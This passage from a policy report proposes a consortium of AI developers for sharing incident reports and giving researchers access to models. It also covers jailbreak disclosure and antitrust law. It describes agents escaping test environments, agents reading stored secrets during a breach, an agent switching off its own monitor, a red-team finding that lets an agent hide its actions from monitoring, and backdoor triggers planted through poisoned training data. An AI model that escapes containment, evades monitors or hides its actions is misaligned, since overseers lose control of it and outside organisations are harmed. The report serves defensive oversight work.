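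But OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance, and SAFE offers no legal protection to companies that report. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, but most of the alliance's roughly 120 members have much less to report than a frontier developer does.

Other proposals would create an AI version of an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), like those in banking and other sectors. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want the Department of Homeland Security to set one up for frontier developers and national security agencies to exchange threat intelligence. They worry mainly that someone will secretly tamper with a model. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is planning to do this, while the developer has the logs that would reveal an attempt.

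SAFE would instead admit developers, companies that use AI models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could observe but would have no control. Such a broad membership can spread advice widely, but few developers would share details of an unfixed flaw in their defences with it.

A consortium could have an inner group for sensitive reports and send finished advice to everyone else. The inner group should include developers, testing contractors and the cloud companies that host members' models. One contractor's test environment affected several developers in 2026, so a group of only developers could miss the one organisation that deals with all of them. A government department could join for intelligence about foreign attackers without seeing every near miss. If it ran the whole centre, companies might assume that anything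 they reported could reach prosecutors.

### Flaws that outsiders find

Independent researchers find many of the jailbreaks that developers need to know about, and some of these jailbreaks work on several companies' models. But a researcher may have no safe way to tell everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks.

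For jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, both companies require researchers to join a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same problem. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may also tell other affected companies.

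Other companies may not act on a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines, but a slow repair doesn't justify refusing a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also disagree with Google, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

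Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade their severity by a common standard and notify all affected developers at once. Researchers could publish after a limited delay. The idea comes from the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for ordinary software since 1988. A group of universities has built FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes it as a working demonstration, so it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

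A consortium could act as this clearinghouse or forward reports to one. It would at least need to require members to accept reports from outside researchers and let those researchers warn other members. Otherwise, members might learn of a shared flaw only after somebody posted it online.

### Why companies keep quiet

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's record of a danger "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". OpenAI's experience is unlikely to reassure other companies. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face attack, after 15 states had told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

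A company that admits a failure can also lose customers, especially if its competitors have had similar failures and said nothing. Rivals might learn from its report how it trains its models or when it plans to release the next one, and any member could leak the report. Staying silent avoids all of these risks, while most of the benefit of reporting goes to others.

Sometimes companies are simply disorganised. In September, OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it often waited to publish several cases together, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Under its new rules, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones can take longer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.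 This is an improvement, but OpenAI's own staff still decide what to publish.

The law doesn't yet fill this gap. The European Union requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

### What aviation and banking did about it

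In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after making the same mistake. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the organisation that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports. It removes the names before adding a report to its database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes are not protected. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, notes that the system has received well over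 a million reports without exposing anyone's identity, and criticises SAFE for copying the idea without the protections.

NVIDIA's Justin Boitano said the records an AI agent leaves would help experts work out what had gone wrong, like an aircraft's flight recorder. In aviation, however, accident investigators with legal powers read the flight recorders, while NASA mostly gets short accounts from individuals who want to keep their licences. SAFE would ask companies for both the candid accounts that pilots give NASA and the evidence that accident investigators collect, although it can neither waive penalties nor compel anyone to hand over records.

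A consortium cannot stop a victim from suing, and it shouldn't try to. But a legislature could bar courts and regulators from using the report while leaving the underlying logs available as evidence. The company would then lose nothing by reporting honestly, and the victim could still prove what happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine systems in safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels. AI probably needs both, with mandatory reports when outsiders are harmed and protected voluntary reports for near misses.

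American banks founded their information-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged critical industries to set up such bodies. Members can submit reports anonymously, and colour-coded labels show how widely recipients may share information. A red label, for example, restricts it to the people who receive it directly. In 2012 and 2013, attackers flooded one American bank's website after another with traffic, and banks used the centre to exchange details of the attacks so that the next target could prepare.

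Banks mostly share information about criminals who attack them, which is much less embarrassing than admitting that their own systems attacked somebody else. FS-ISAC is therefore a good model for the Forum's second category, threats from outsiders, but it offers little evidence of whether companies will report their own accidents. NASA's system is the better model for accident reports.

### A workable commitment

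The following rules borrow SAFE's deadlines for full incidents, and add a duty to search for similar problems and penalties for silence.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | A model or agent enters an outside system without permission or escapes a test environment; someone copies or alters model weights without authority; or a member finds a flaw that others may share. Unreleased models and contractors' tests count. Intent does not matter. |
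| What about near misses? | Members report any case in which luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented harm. |
| What is the deadline? | 24 hours if other organisations may be in danger, four business days for other incidents and ten for near misses. A factual account follows within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90. |
| When does the clock start? | When any employee or contractor has good reason to suspect a reportable event. |
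| Who receives it? | A small office of permanent consortium staff, with no secondees. It sends alerts to members and the relevant suppliers. |
| What may the company remove? | Personal data, training methods, business plans and, in alerts to members, its own name. It may not remove the dates, the safeguard that failed or the signs by which others can recognise the problem. |
| When do affected outsiders hear? | Within 24 hours of the company identifying them, even if it is not yet certain what happened. |
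| What must other members do? | Search their own records and answer within five business days. |
| What if a member fails to report? | The consortium publishes the failure, orders an outside review at the member's expense and suspends its votes. Urgent security alerts continue. |

Near misses are probably the most useful reports, because companies have little reason to reveal them otherwise. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made this point in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. He added that an agent's misbehaviour often leaves "no patch to issue", so systems built for software flaws have no place to record it.

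There could be many near misses, though. If a developer ran a million tests a month and one in a thousand produced a near miss, the office would get 1,000 reports a month from that company alone. Members could instead report each new kind of near miss separately and send a monthly count of the rest. A sudden rise in that count would be worth investigating even if each case looked harmless.

The reporting deadline is counted from when an employee first suspects a problem, because otherwise a company could delay indefinitely by continuing to investigate. Some early reports will be wrong, and the office should let companies correct them without penalty, or they will wait to report until they are certain.

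The consortium would also need a way to find problems that members don't report. Outside reviewers could check a random sample of test logs, and employees could contact the office without asking their managers. Random checks would find widespread problems but would usually miss rare ones. Anthropic's six runs were about one in every 23,500 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including one of them. Reviewers should therefore also search for signs of problems that other members have reported.

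A fine would make little difference on its own. If OpenAI's revenue is close to the reported $70 billion a year, it takes in $10 million in about 75 minutes. Publicity would hurt more, and so would an outside review the company could not control. Cutting a member off from security alerts would punish it more harshly, but would leave its customers and potential victims less safe.

### One vulnerability, from discovery to repair

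Suppose an engineer at developer A finds on Monday 1 March that agents have been getting onto the internet through a fault in software that four other developers use. One of A's agents has also read a small shop's customer list.

A stops the tests that day and tells the software's supplier. By Tuesday it has told the shop what the agent read and when, and given it a contact. A also has to report to the consortium within 24 hours, because other developers may be exposed. In that report, A says it doesn't yet know how many of its agents got out.

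On Wednesday the reporting office alerts members and their testing contractors. The alert names the software, explains how to disable it safely and lists the signs to look for in old logs. It leaves out A's name and the steps an agent could take to exploit the fault.

The other four developers have until Wednesday 10 March to answer. B and E find nothing. C finds two runs in which its own agents reached the internet and starts a separate report. D cannot tell, because it deletes its test logs after two weeks. The office records D's answer as "unknown" instead of "no" and asks D to keep its logs longer.

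The supplier produces a repair on 19 March. Before members restart their tests, consortium researchers try it on a sealed copy of the system and find that it closes the original route but leaves a similar one open. The supplier corrects this a week later. On 31 March A submits its factual account, and the office publishes a version that names A, because the incident affected an outsider. By 30 May A has shown that its test environment has a second barrier that works even if this software fails. The office then deletes the technical details and keeps a description of what went wrong.

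Under existing arrangements, A might have done most of this voluntarily, but C would probably have learned of its own agents' escapes much later, if ever. The researchers would also have missed that several developers relied on the same software to contain their agents. Knowing this, the researchers could decide whether to develop a better barrier for everyone.

### Would the reports become a target?

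A collection of unrepaired flaws in the world's most capable AI companies would be very valuable to a hostile state. In 2013 hackers broke into a similar collection, Microsoft's internal database of software flaws, which included serious ones it had not yet fixed. Former employees said the database had been poorly protected. Microsoft found no evidence that the hackers had used the stolen information in other attacks, but its customers did not learn of the theft until Reuters revealed it four years later.

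A reporting office that used AI agents to sort its reports would face another danger, because an escaped agent, or a person controlling one, could get a list of other places to attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that while OpenAI's agents were loose in its internal systems in July 2026, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

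How much a thief could steal depends on how quickly members repair flaws and whether the office then deletes the details. If members report $\lambda$ flaws a month and each takes an average of $T$ months to repair, the average number waiting for repair is

$$
N = \lambda T
$$

If the office received ten reports a month and each flaw took three months to repair, it would hold details of about 30 unrepaired flaws at a time. Cutting the repair time to one month would reduce this to about ten. If the office never deleted anything, it would hold details of 360 flaws after three years. Many of the repaired flaws would still be useful to attackers, because some companies are slow to install repairs.

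The office could reduce the damage further by not collecting the most dangerous details. For most alerts it needs to know which software is affected, how to recognise the problem and whom to contact. The company that found the flaw could keep the working attack on its own systems and show it to the supplier directly. If the consortium's researchers needed to reproduce the attack, they could do so on computers not connected to the office's network. No AI agent should have access to the full set of reports.

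If members refused to share the flaws they found, those flaws would still be in the finders' records, and other developers would keep using the vulnerable software. Sharing the details of a flaw that affects only one company does little for its rivals and creates another copy to steal, so the office should take only a brief summary. When several members depend on the same software, a prompt warning is probably worth the risk, since an attacker who finds the flaw independently could use it against all of them.

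## How could proprietary data block the research, and what access would prevent that?

Researchers can learn from an incident report that an agent escaped, but to find out why, they usually need the model, its complete logs and some of its training data, which developers keep secret. Without this access, a consortium could still work on secure hardware and permission systems, but it would struggle to detect tampered models, explain agents' failures or test how well its members protect their weights. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside researchers work inside the company, on terms that a consortium could partly copy.

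### Which projects need which data

Researchers can check for tampering by examining a model's answers (a black-box test) or its weights (a white-box test), as Banerjee and Aarne explain. A black-box test should expose a model trained to repeat a government's propaganda, because the bias appears in ordinary answers. A hidden trigger is much harder to find this way. If the trigger is three words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all. A saboteur could also make the trigger require two clues at once, such as American-looking code and the name of a company that never appears in the developer's own tests.

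Researchers who have a model's weights can look for unusual patterns in its internal calculations. Nobody has a reliable way to do this yet, and outsiders can hardly develop one for frontier models whose weights they don't have.

Training records matter too. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). If 250 such documents were among a billion, someone who read a million at random would have about a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Checking where the documents came from and who had altered the collection would be more efficient, but that requires records of origin and logs that staff cannot secretly edit.

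METR says outside investigators of agents' failures should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. Ideally they would also do ablation tests, in which they remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

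The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much smaller. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for only two days but invited the investigators back twice when the data proved inadequate. They could not question the main model involved, known as HPIM, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. To get through the transcripts in time, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. Readers pointed out in the paper's online discussion that, in one case, an AI analyst had failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

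To test a developer's defences, researchers need to know how its internal systems work, which they can't learn from a chatbot account alone. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to attack the system that monitors its agents. With access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, they found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A METR employee had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in a similar three-week exercise, the results of which were published in March.

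| Project | Private data it needs | What researchers can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting tampered models | Weights, training data and records of its origin | Plant triggers in open-weight models and try to find them |
| Studying agents' failures | The models involved, full transcripts, training data, interviews | Test public agents in a sealed copy of a company network |
| Protecting weights from thieves and insiders | Network plans, access rules, security logs, permission to attack real systems | Build a mock data centre and attack that |
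| Confidential computing and secure hardware | Requirements for speed and memory, but not the weights | Most of the work, using open-weight models |
| Permission systems for agents | Examples of how permissions have failed | Nearly all the work |

### What can researchers do without private data?

Open-weight models are the best substitute, because researchers can plant a trigger themselves and check whether a test finds it. They can also study a real case from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text created a backdoor that let users bypass the model's safeguards. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can study this backdoor but cannot search the data for anything other people planted.

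A detection method that fails on a small open model will probably fail on a frontier model too, but success on the small model is weaker evidence that it will work on the frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned malicious behaviour from a little poisoned data faster than smaller ones. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI also found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The consortium could develop its methods on open models and then spend a few weeks trying the finished methods on each member's models, which would require much less access than doing all the work on those models.

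Public interfaces are enough to find jailbreaks, but a developer can change the model during an experiment or block the researcher's account. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that few developers had an adequate appeals process for suspended researchers, and that existing legal protections might not be enough. Members could solve both problems fairly cheaply by promising not to suspend the consortium's accounts and by giving it continued access to old versions of their models.

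### Why do developers refuse?

Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the secret may be what the researchers need to study. Anthropic, for example, does not show METR its models' architecture (the design of the network). But Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had warned colleagues that some new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. The consortium could send a few named employees to study such a design at the developer's office, and exclude staff seconded from rival companies from the project.

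Users' privacy is easier to protect. The developer can remove names and other personal details from conversations, or researchers can use transcripts of the developer's own tests, which involve no customers.

Some material is dangerous in itself, such as a working attack or a model that has already broken into another company. It should stay on isolated machines, where researchers can go to study it. OpenAI had good reason to lock HPIM away, but it could perhaps have let the investigators question a copy on a computer with no network connection.

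A developer's contracts with data suppliers or customers may also forbid disclosure. The index behind Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives developers credit for explaining what they pay for licensed data, or for stating that a contract prevents them from doing so. OpenAI did neither and scored zero. A consortium cannot override existing contracts, but it can require members to identify the clauses that prevent disclosure, ask the other party for permission and allow security research in new contracts.

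A company shouldn't withhold data just because it is embarrassing, and OpenAI has accepted this in its agreement with Apollo. But a log showing that a manager ignored an alert may also contain training code, which gives the company a plausible excuse to withhold it. Someone neutral would have to read the log to decide whether withholding it is justified.

Sometimes the obstacle is just the work of providing access. Anthropic once said that collaborating with METR had required significant science and engineering support. A person familiar with the work explained in a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that keeping a model running with the right access controls had been difficult while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems. A consortium could pay for an engineer at each member to handle this.

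OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made employees more cautious about helping outsiders. The company said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside researcher. The three say they never received a written explanation.

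Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but in any case an engineer at a member company would want to know what she may safely tell the consortium. Members should give staff a written list of permitted subjects, name someone to ask about unclear cases, and promise not to punish them for disclosures that follow the list.

### Levels of access

| Level | What researchers can use | Example | What they still cannot see |
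|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Released models, on the same terms as customers | Most academic research | Why a model behaves as it does |
| Research interface | Released models with some safeguards switched off, often with free credits | Some of METR's tests | Weights and training data |
| Unreleased models | Internal models, including their written reasoning | METR's tests for its May 2026 risk report | Most of how the developer trained them |
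| Selected internal records | Code, training data and intermediate versions of models, for an agreed question | Apollo at OpenAI | Anything outside the question |
| Employee-like access | Company computers, office space, internal systems and conversations with staff | METR at Anthropic | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture |

Most of the consortium's engineers would not need employee-like access. Someone designing a secure chip, for example, can work from a specification. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes "methodology reviews", in which outsiders review how a company tested a risk without repeating the tests. Such reviews may be enough for some other questions. Investigators of an incident need broader access because they do not know beforehand which document or conversation will matter. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio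 that employees "help you find your blind spots".

At every level, developers can let researchers study some data without giving them a copy.

| Method | How it works | What it may fail to protect | What it may fail to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the owner's premises | Researchers use company computers that stay in the building | Anything a researcher can remember | Whatever the hosts do not show them |
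| Code sent to the data | Researchers write a program; the developer runs it and returns the results | Secrets that someone can deduce by comparing several results | Problems nobody thought to search for |
| Secure enclave | A sealed part of a processor runs an agreed program on data the researchers cannot see | Data that leaks through a hardware flaw or through the results | Data the developer never loaded |
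| Redacted logs | The developer removes secrets before handing the logs over | Details that readers can guess from what is left | The cause of a failure, if it was in the deleted part |

Suppose researchers want to know whether a known piece of poisoned text is in a member developer's training data. They write a search program, and the developer's engineers check that it cannot copy documents out. An enclave runs the program, returns the number of matches and proves that nobody altered the code. The researchers never see the data, but they cannot be sure that the developer loaded all of it.

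To reduce that doubt, the developer could make a digital fingerprint of each batch of data during training and deposit the fingerprints with the consortium. If anyone later changed a batch, its fingerprint would no longer match. The researchers would still have to trust that the developer had fingerprinted every batch it used.

Even simple counts can reveal private information. If one search finds 41 conversations about a medical condition and the same search without a particular hospital finds 40, the researchers have learned that one of that hospital's conversations was about the condition. The developer could withhold very small counts or add small random errors to the results, but a count of poisoned documents might be so small that either precaution would hide it.

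### The embedded evaluators of 2026

METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR says that by May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were letting it test internal models for a published report, though they had to approve any non-public evidence it included.

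Anthropic went further on 15 October, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, and it compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

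METR is the only evaluator with these rights so far. Anthropic's lowest tier is for narrow investigations, and evaluators in it need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and are free to publish, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio up.

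In November OpenAI promised its four embedded assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions saved during training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements at length.

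| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run, although METR chooses what to look for in it |
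| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove evidence from Apollo's two reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal weakens its case. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learned only from talking to an employee, but it can say when OpenAI declines to give it. These terms protect quite well against quiet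 suppression, but readers may have to take some conclusions on trust.

METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour at OpenAI and asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion in November. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closer to doing so in early 2027, when it plans to examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

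These terms are better than those of July and August, when METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring. They gave the company a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not say what OpenAI had removed. But each evaluator still has to negotiate separately with a company that can decline to invite it back. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for "small improvements to access and scope" after OpenAI's chief executive had promised them much more. A consortium that had to negotiate access for every project would lose months.

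### Terms for the contract

The founders could agree on access once, in the contract that members sign when they join. They would have some models to work from, including AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations to which METR contributed, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The main terms could be:

- Default access. The contract lists the data for each kind of project, and members supply it unless they can justify a refusal. For models, the founders could adapt a rule from the commenter who had explained Anthropic's difficulties: if ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one outside evaluator can use it too. A developer could get round this by admitting only nine people, so the rule should also cover every model involved in an incident.

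- Preservation. After an incident, the member keeps the model, logs and relevant training data for at least a year. It may lock them away, but it may not delete them or make them impossible to study.

- Written refusals. A member has five working days to refuse, give its reason and offer the closest substitute it can, such as a visit instead of a copy.

- A neutral arbiter. The arbiter reads the disputed material and decides within ten working days. If the arbiter is late, researchers may see the material on the member's premises in the meantime. The consortium appoints arbiters for fixed terms, and none of them may own shares in a developer or have worked for one recently.

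- Ownership and licences. Members keep their data and existing technology. The consortium owns what its researchers invent, and members can use it free of charge. Other developers should get urgent security fixes free too, but they could pay for a licence to use a new chip design. No member may patent an improvement and then stop the others from using it.

- Publication. Members have 30 days to mark trade secrets in a draft and, as suggested earlier, 90 days to repair a weakness. The consortium then publishes, and notes where it has left something out. If a member does not answer a request to confirm an employee's statement within ten working days, the researchers may publish the statement as unconfirmed.

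Suppose researchers ask for 2,000 pages of transcripts from a test in which an agent switched off its own monitor. The developer refuses on the fifth day, saying the transcripts reveal how it trains agents. By the fifteenth day, the arbiter has found that only 40 pages reveal this. The researchers get the other 1,960 pages and read those 40 at the developer's office. If the developer still refused, the consortium could publish the decision and ask a court to enforce the contract.

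### Would wider access help thieves?

A thief could trick or bribe anyone with access, and evaluators can also be careless. METR (2026) describes two such incidents. In March, one of its researchers put an AI-written program on a personal server, and a flaw in the program silently switched off the login. An attacker asked an agent on the server for its access key, then used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks. In May, while other attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a route into a database where some sensitive data had been stored by mistake. METR found no sign that the attackers had used this route, and an independent researcher reported the flaw.

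METR was already careful about secrecy before this. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames for unreleased models. Only people evaluating a model may see its outputs. If a specialist organisation with these rules still made such mistakes, a new consortium probably would too. The rules also limit what the public learns, because METR's staff are told not to draw on private knowledge when commenting on developers.

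Let $q$ be the yearly chance that a developer's secrets leak through the consortium, and $d$ the amount by which the consortium's research reduces the chance that they leak from the developer itself. If both are small, access makes the developer safer when

$$
d > q
$$

For example, if a developer has a 5 per cent yearly chance of a serious leak and the consortium adds 1 percentage point, the research must cut the original 5 per cent to below 4 per cent to be worth the risk on security grounds alone. That seems achievable for a developer with poor defences, but less so for one that is already very careful.

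As with incident reports, the consortium should store as little as possible. Researchers should work with a developer's most sensitive data on the developer's own computers, and the consortium should end their access when a project finishes. A thief who broke into the consortium would then find reports and some test results, but no weights. Companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to rivals, which keeping the data on the developer's computers doesn't prevent. Smaller teams and the rules on changing jobs described earlier would help, though researchers will still remember good ideas. Members could reasonably refuse to let copies of their frontier models' weights leave their premises, since researchers can do the white-box tests there.

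## Does competition law allow rivals to do this together?

In the United States, competition (antitrust) law probably allows most of what the consortium would do, because pooling research on a shared danger seldom harms customers. The biggest legal risk is an agreement to delay or limit products, even for safety. Companies may also hesitate over lawful work, because their customers can sue them even if the government doesn't object.

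### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as unlawful in themselves, or "per se". If two bakers fix the price of bread, they can't defend it by showing that the price was fair. Agreements to divide markets or restrict output normally get the same treatment, because they nearly always hurt customers. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks most joint safety work would probably pass that test.

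Courts do not automatically count preventing a disaster as a benefit of an agreement between rivals. An engineering society had banned its members from competitive bidding, on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for customers. To defend joint research, an AI developer would therefore do better to argue that it gives customers a more secure product sooner, rather than that competition is dangerous.

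The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Even if a friendly administration promised not to sue, states and private plaintiffs still could, and private plaintiffs who win normally get three times what they lost.

An older case involved a joint programme much like an AI security consortium. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American car makers of using joint research on exhaust pollution to slow progress. The companies had agreed to share patents on pollution controls, and the department alleged that they had also agreed not to install new devices ahead of one another. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. Like AI developers, the car makers were studying harm that their products did to outsiders, and the department alleged that they had stopped competing to reduce it. A consortium's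 members should therefore stay free to do their own security research and to install a new defence before anyone else does.

### Where a consortium could get into trouble

Felstead discusses four concerns about joint safety work: limits on output, price fixing, market division and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. A consortium with sensible aims could raise any of them unintentionally.

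Agreements to limit output raise the most serious concerns. Felstead examines a plan by the researchers Alaga and Schuett under which developers would pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that pauses on its own is unlikely to break the law, because it has made no agreement with anyone. Developers that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable risk that a court will find it unlawful per se. They could instead each hire the same auditor and promise to pause if anyone's model fails. A court might see little difference, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. Pausing because a law requires it does not violate antitrust law.

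The consortium would face this problem after a bad incident. Its researchers could warn members that a test environment is leaking and advise them to stop using it, leaving each member to decide for itself. A rule that nobody may restart until the consortium approves the repair would be closer to the shared-auditor plan. A court might be lenient if the halt lasted only a few days and affected only internal tests, but members could not count on that.

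Members risk fixing prices when they try to recover the cost of the research. Each may decide to raise its own prices, but they may not agree to add the same security surcharge or to keep their best-protected models above a certain price. Spending the money on safety would not be a defence.

Dividing up research topics is legally much safer than dividing up customers. One member could lead the work on containment and another the work on secure hardware, as long as both stay free to work on either. If they agreed that one would sell to hospitals and the other to banks, a court would probably rule the agreement illegal whatever their reasons.

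Competition law also protects employees. In 2010 Google, Apple and four other technology companies settled a Justice Department case over promises not to approach one another's staff. The consortium can set its own salaries, but its members should not agree to cap the pay of staff they lend to it or promise not to hire one another's researchers.

Information sharing would need the most attention from day to day. Someone who tests an unreleased model may learn when it will launch and what it can do, which would help a competitor plan its products. The rules suggested earlier, which keep secondees out of the reporting office and away from rivals' raw test results, would reduce this risk too. The dues could also cause trouble, because a levy on revenue is calculated from sales figures. Members should send those figures to an outside accountant, who would tell each of them only what it owes.

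| Risk | Activities | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Joint research on confidential computing and other defences; shared tests of public models; incident reports | Leave out prices, customers' names and launch dates |
| Uncertain | Tests of unreleased models; joint orders for secure hardware; a common halt to internal tests after an alert | Use permanent staff for the tests; let each member decide how much to order and when to restart |
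| High | Agreements to delay releases; a common surcharge; sharing out customers; bans on hiring | Avoid them all; only a delay is likely to become lawful through a new exemption |

Felstead also thinks joint testing, incident sharing and joint model development are unlikely to cause serious antitrust problems. The outcome for the middle row is less certain, because it would depend on the details and courts have little experience with such arrangements between AI companies.

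### What a registered research venture gets

The 1984 law that made it easier for SEMATECH's members to talk to one another is still in force, in a broader version called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It covers theoretical work, experiments, prototypes and exchanges of research information, which make up most of the consortium's programme.

Under this law, courts must judge a joint research contract by the rule of reason rather than treat it as automatically illegal. If the venture notifies the Justice Department and the FTC, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. A venture that wins may also be able to recover its legal fees. If customers proved that a badly designed joint standard for secure hardware cost them $100 million, the members would normally owe $300 million, but they would owe $100 million plus interest and costs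 if the venture had notified the agencies. The limit applies only to activities that the notification covers, so the consortium would have to update its notification as its programme grew.

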